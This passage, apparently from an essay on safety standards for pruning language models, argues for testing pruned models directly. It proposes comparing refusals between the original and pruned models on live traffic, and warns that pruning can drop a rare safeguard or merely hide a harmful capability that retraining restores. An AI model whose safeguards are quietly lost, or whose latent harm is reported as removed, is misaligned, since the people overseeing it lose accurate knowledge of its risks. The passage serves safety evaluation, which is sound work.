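One objection is that this standard would block nearly all pruning. Removing half the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model means deleting 6.5 billion weights. Nobody could write a claim for each one, let alone test it with several replacements and search for its backups. Developers would have to give up compression, which makes models cheaper and lets them run on phones and laptops.

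The reply is that nobody needs 6.5 billion claims, because a developer can test the pruned model directly. If it behaves safely, it doesn't matter whether each deleted weight was irrelevant by itself. Some may have mattered and cancelled each other out, like the four nodes in the XOR circuit. A developer who was willing to release the original based on certain safety tests has no obvious reason to reject a pruned version that does as well on them.

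I think this reply is right for most compression. The standard above already relies on it, since every level from internal use onward requires retesting the pruned model.

The final test of the pruned model still needs fresh prompts. The original model may also have a track record, such as a year of use by millions of people and attacks by outside testers, that doesn't automatically carry over to the pruned one. If the deleted parts included a safeguard against something rare, the pruned model can match the original on every test prompt and still be less safe.

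The developer can compare the original and pruned models directly by sending both the same live requests, showing users only the original's answers, and having people check the cases where one model refuses and the other doesn't. This needs far less human checking than judging every answer, and it tests the models on what users really ask. It can't reveal differences on requests that nobody sends during the trial, so the worst-case search has to cover those separately.

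Direct testing is less reassuring when the aim is to remove a harm. A pruned model that gives no harmful answers in testing may still have another way to produce them, as Orgad and colleagues' retrained models did. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can keep searching for other ways and keep a filter outside the model. If the weights will be published, testing should include retraining the pruned model to see whether the harm returns. If it does, pruning has made the harm harder to reach, which may be worthwhile, but the developer shouldn't describe the harm as removed.
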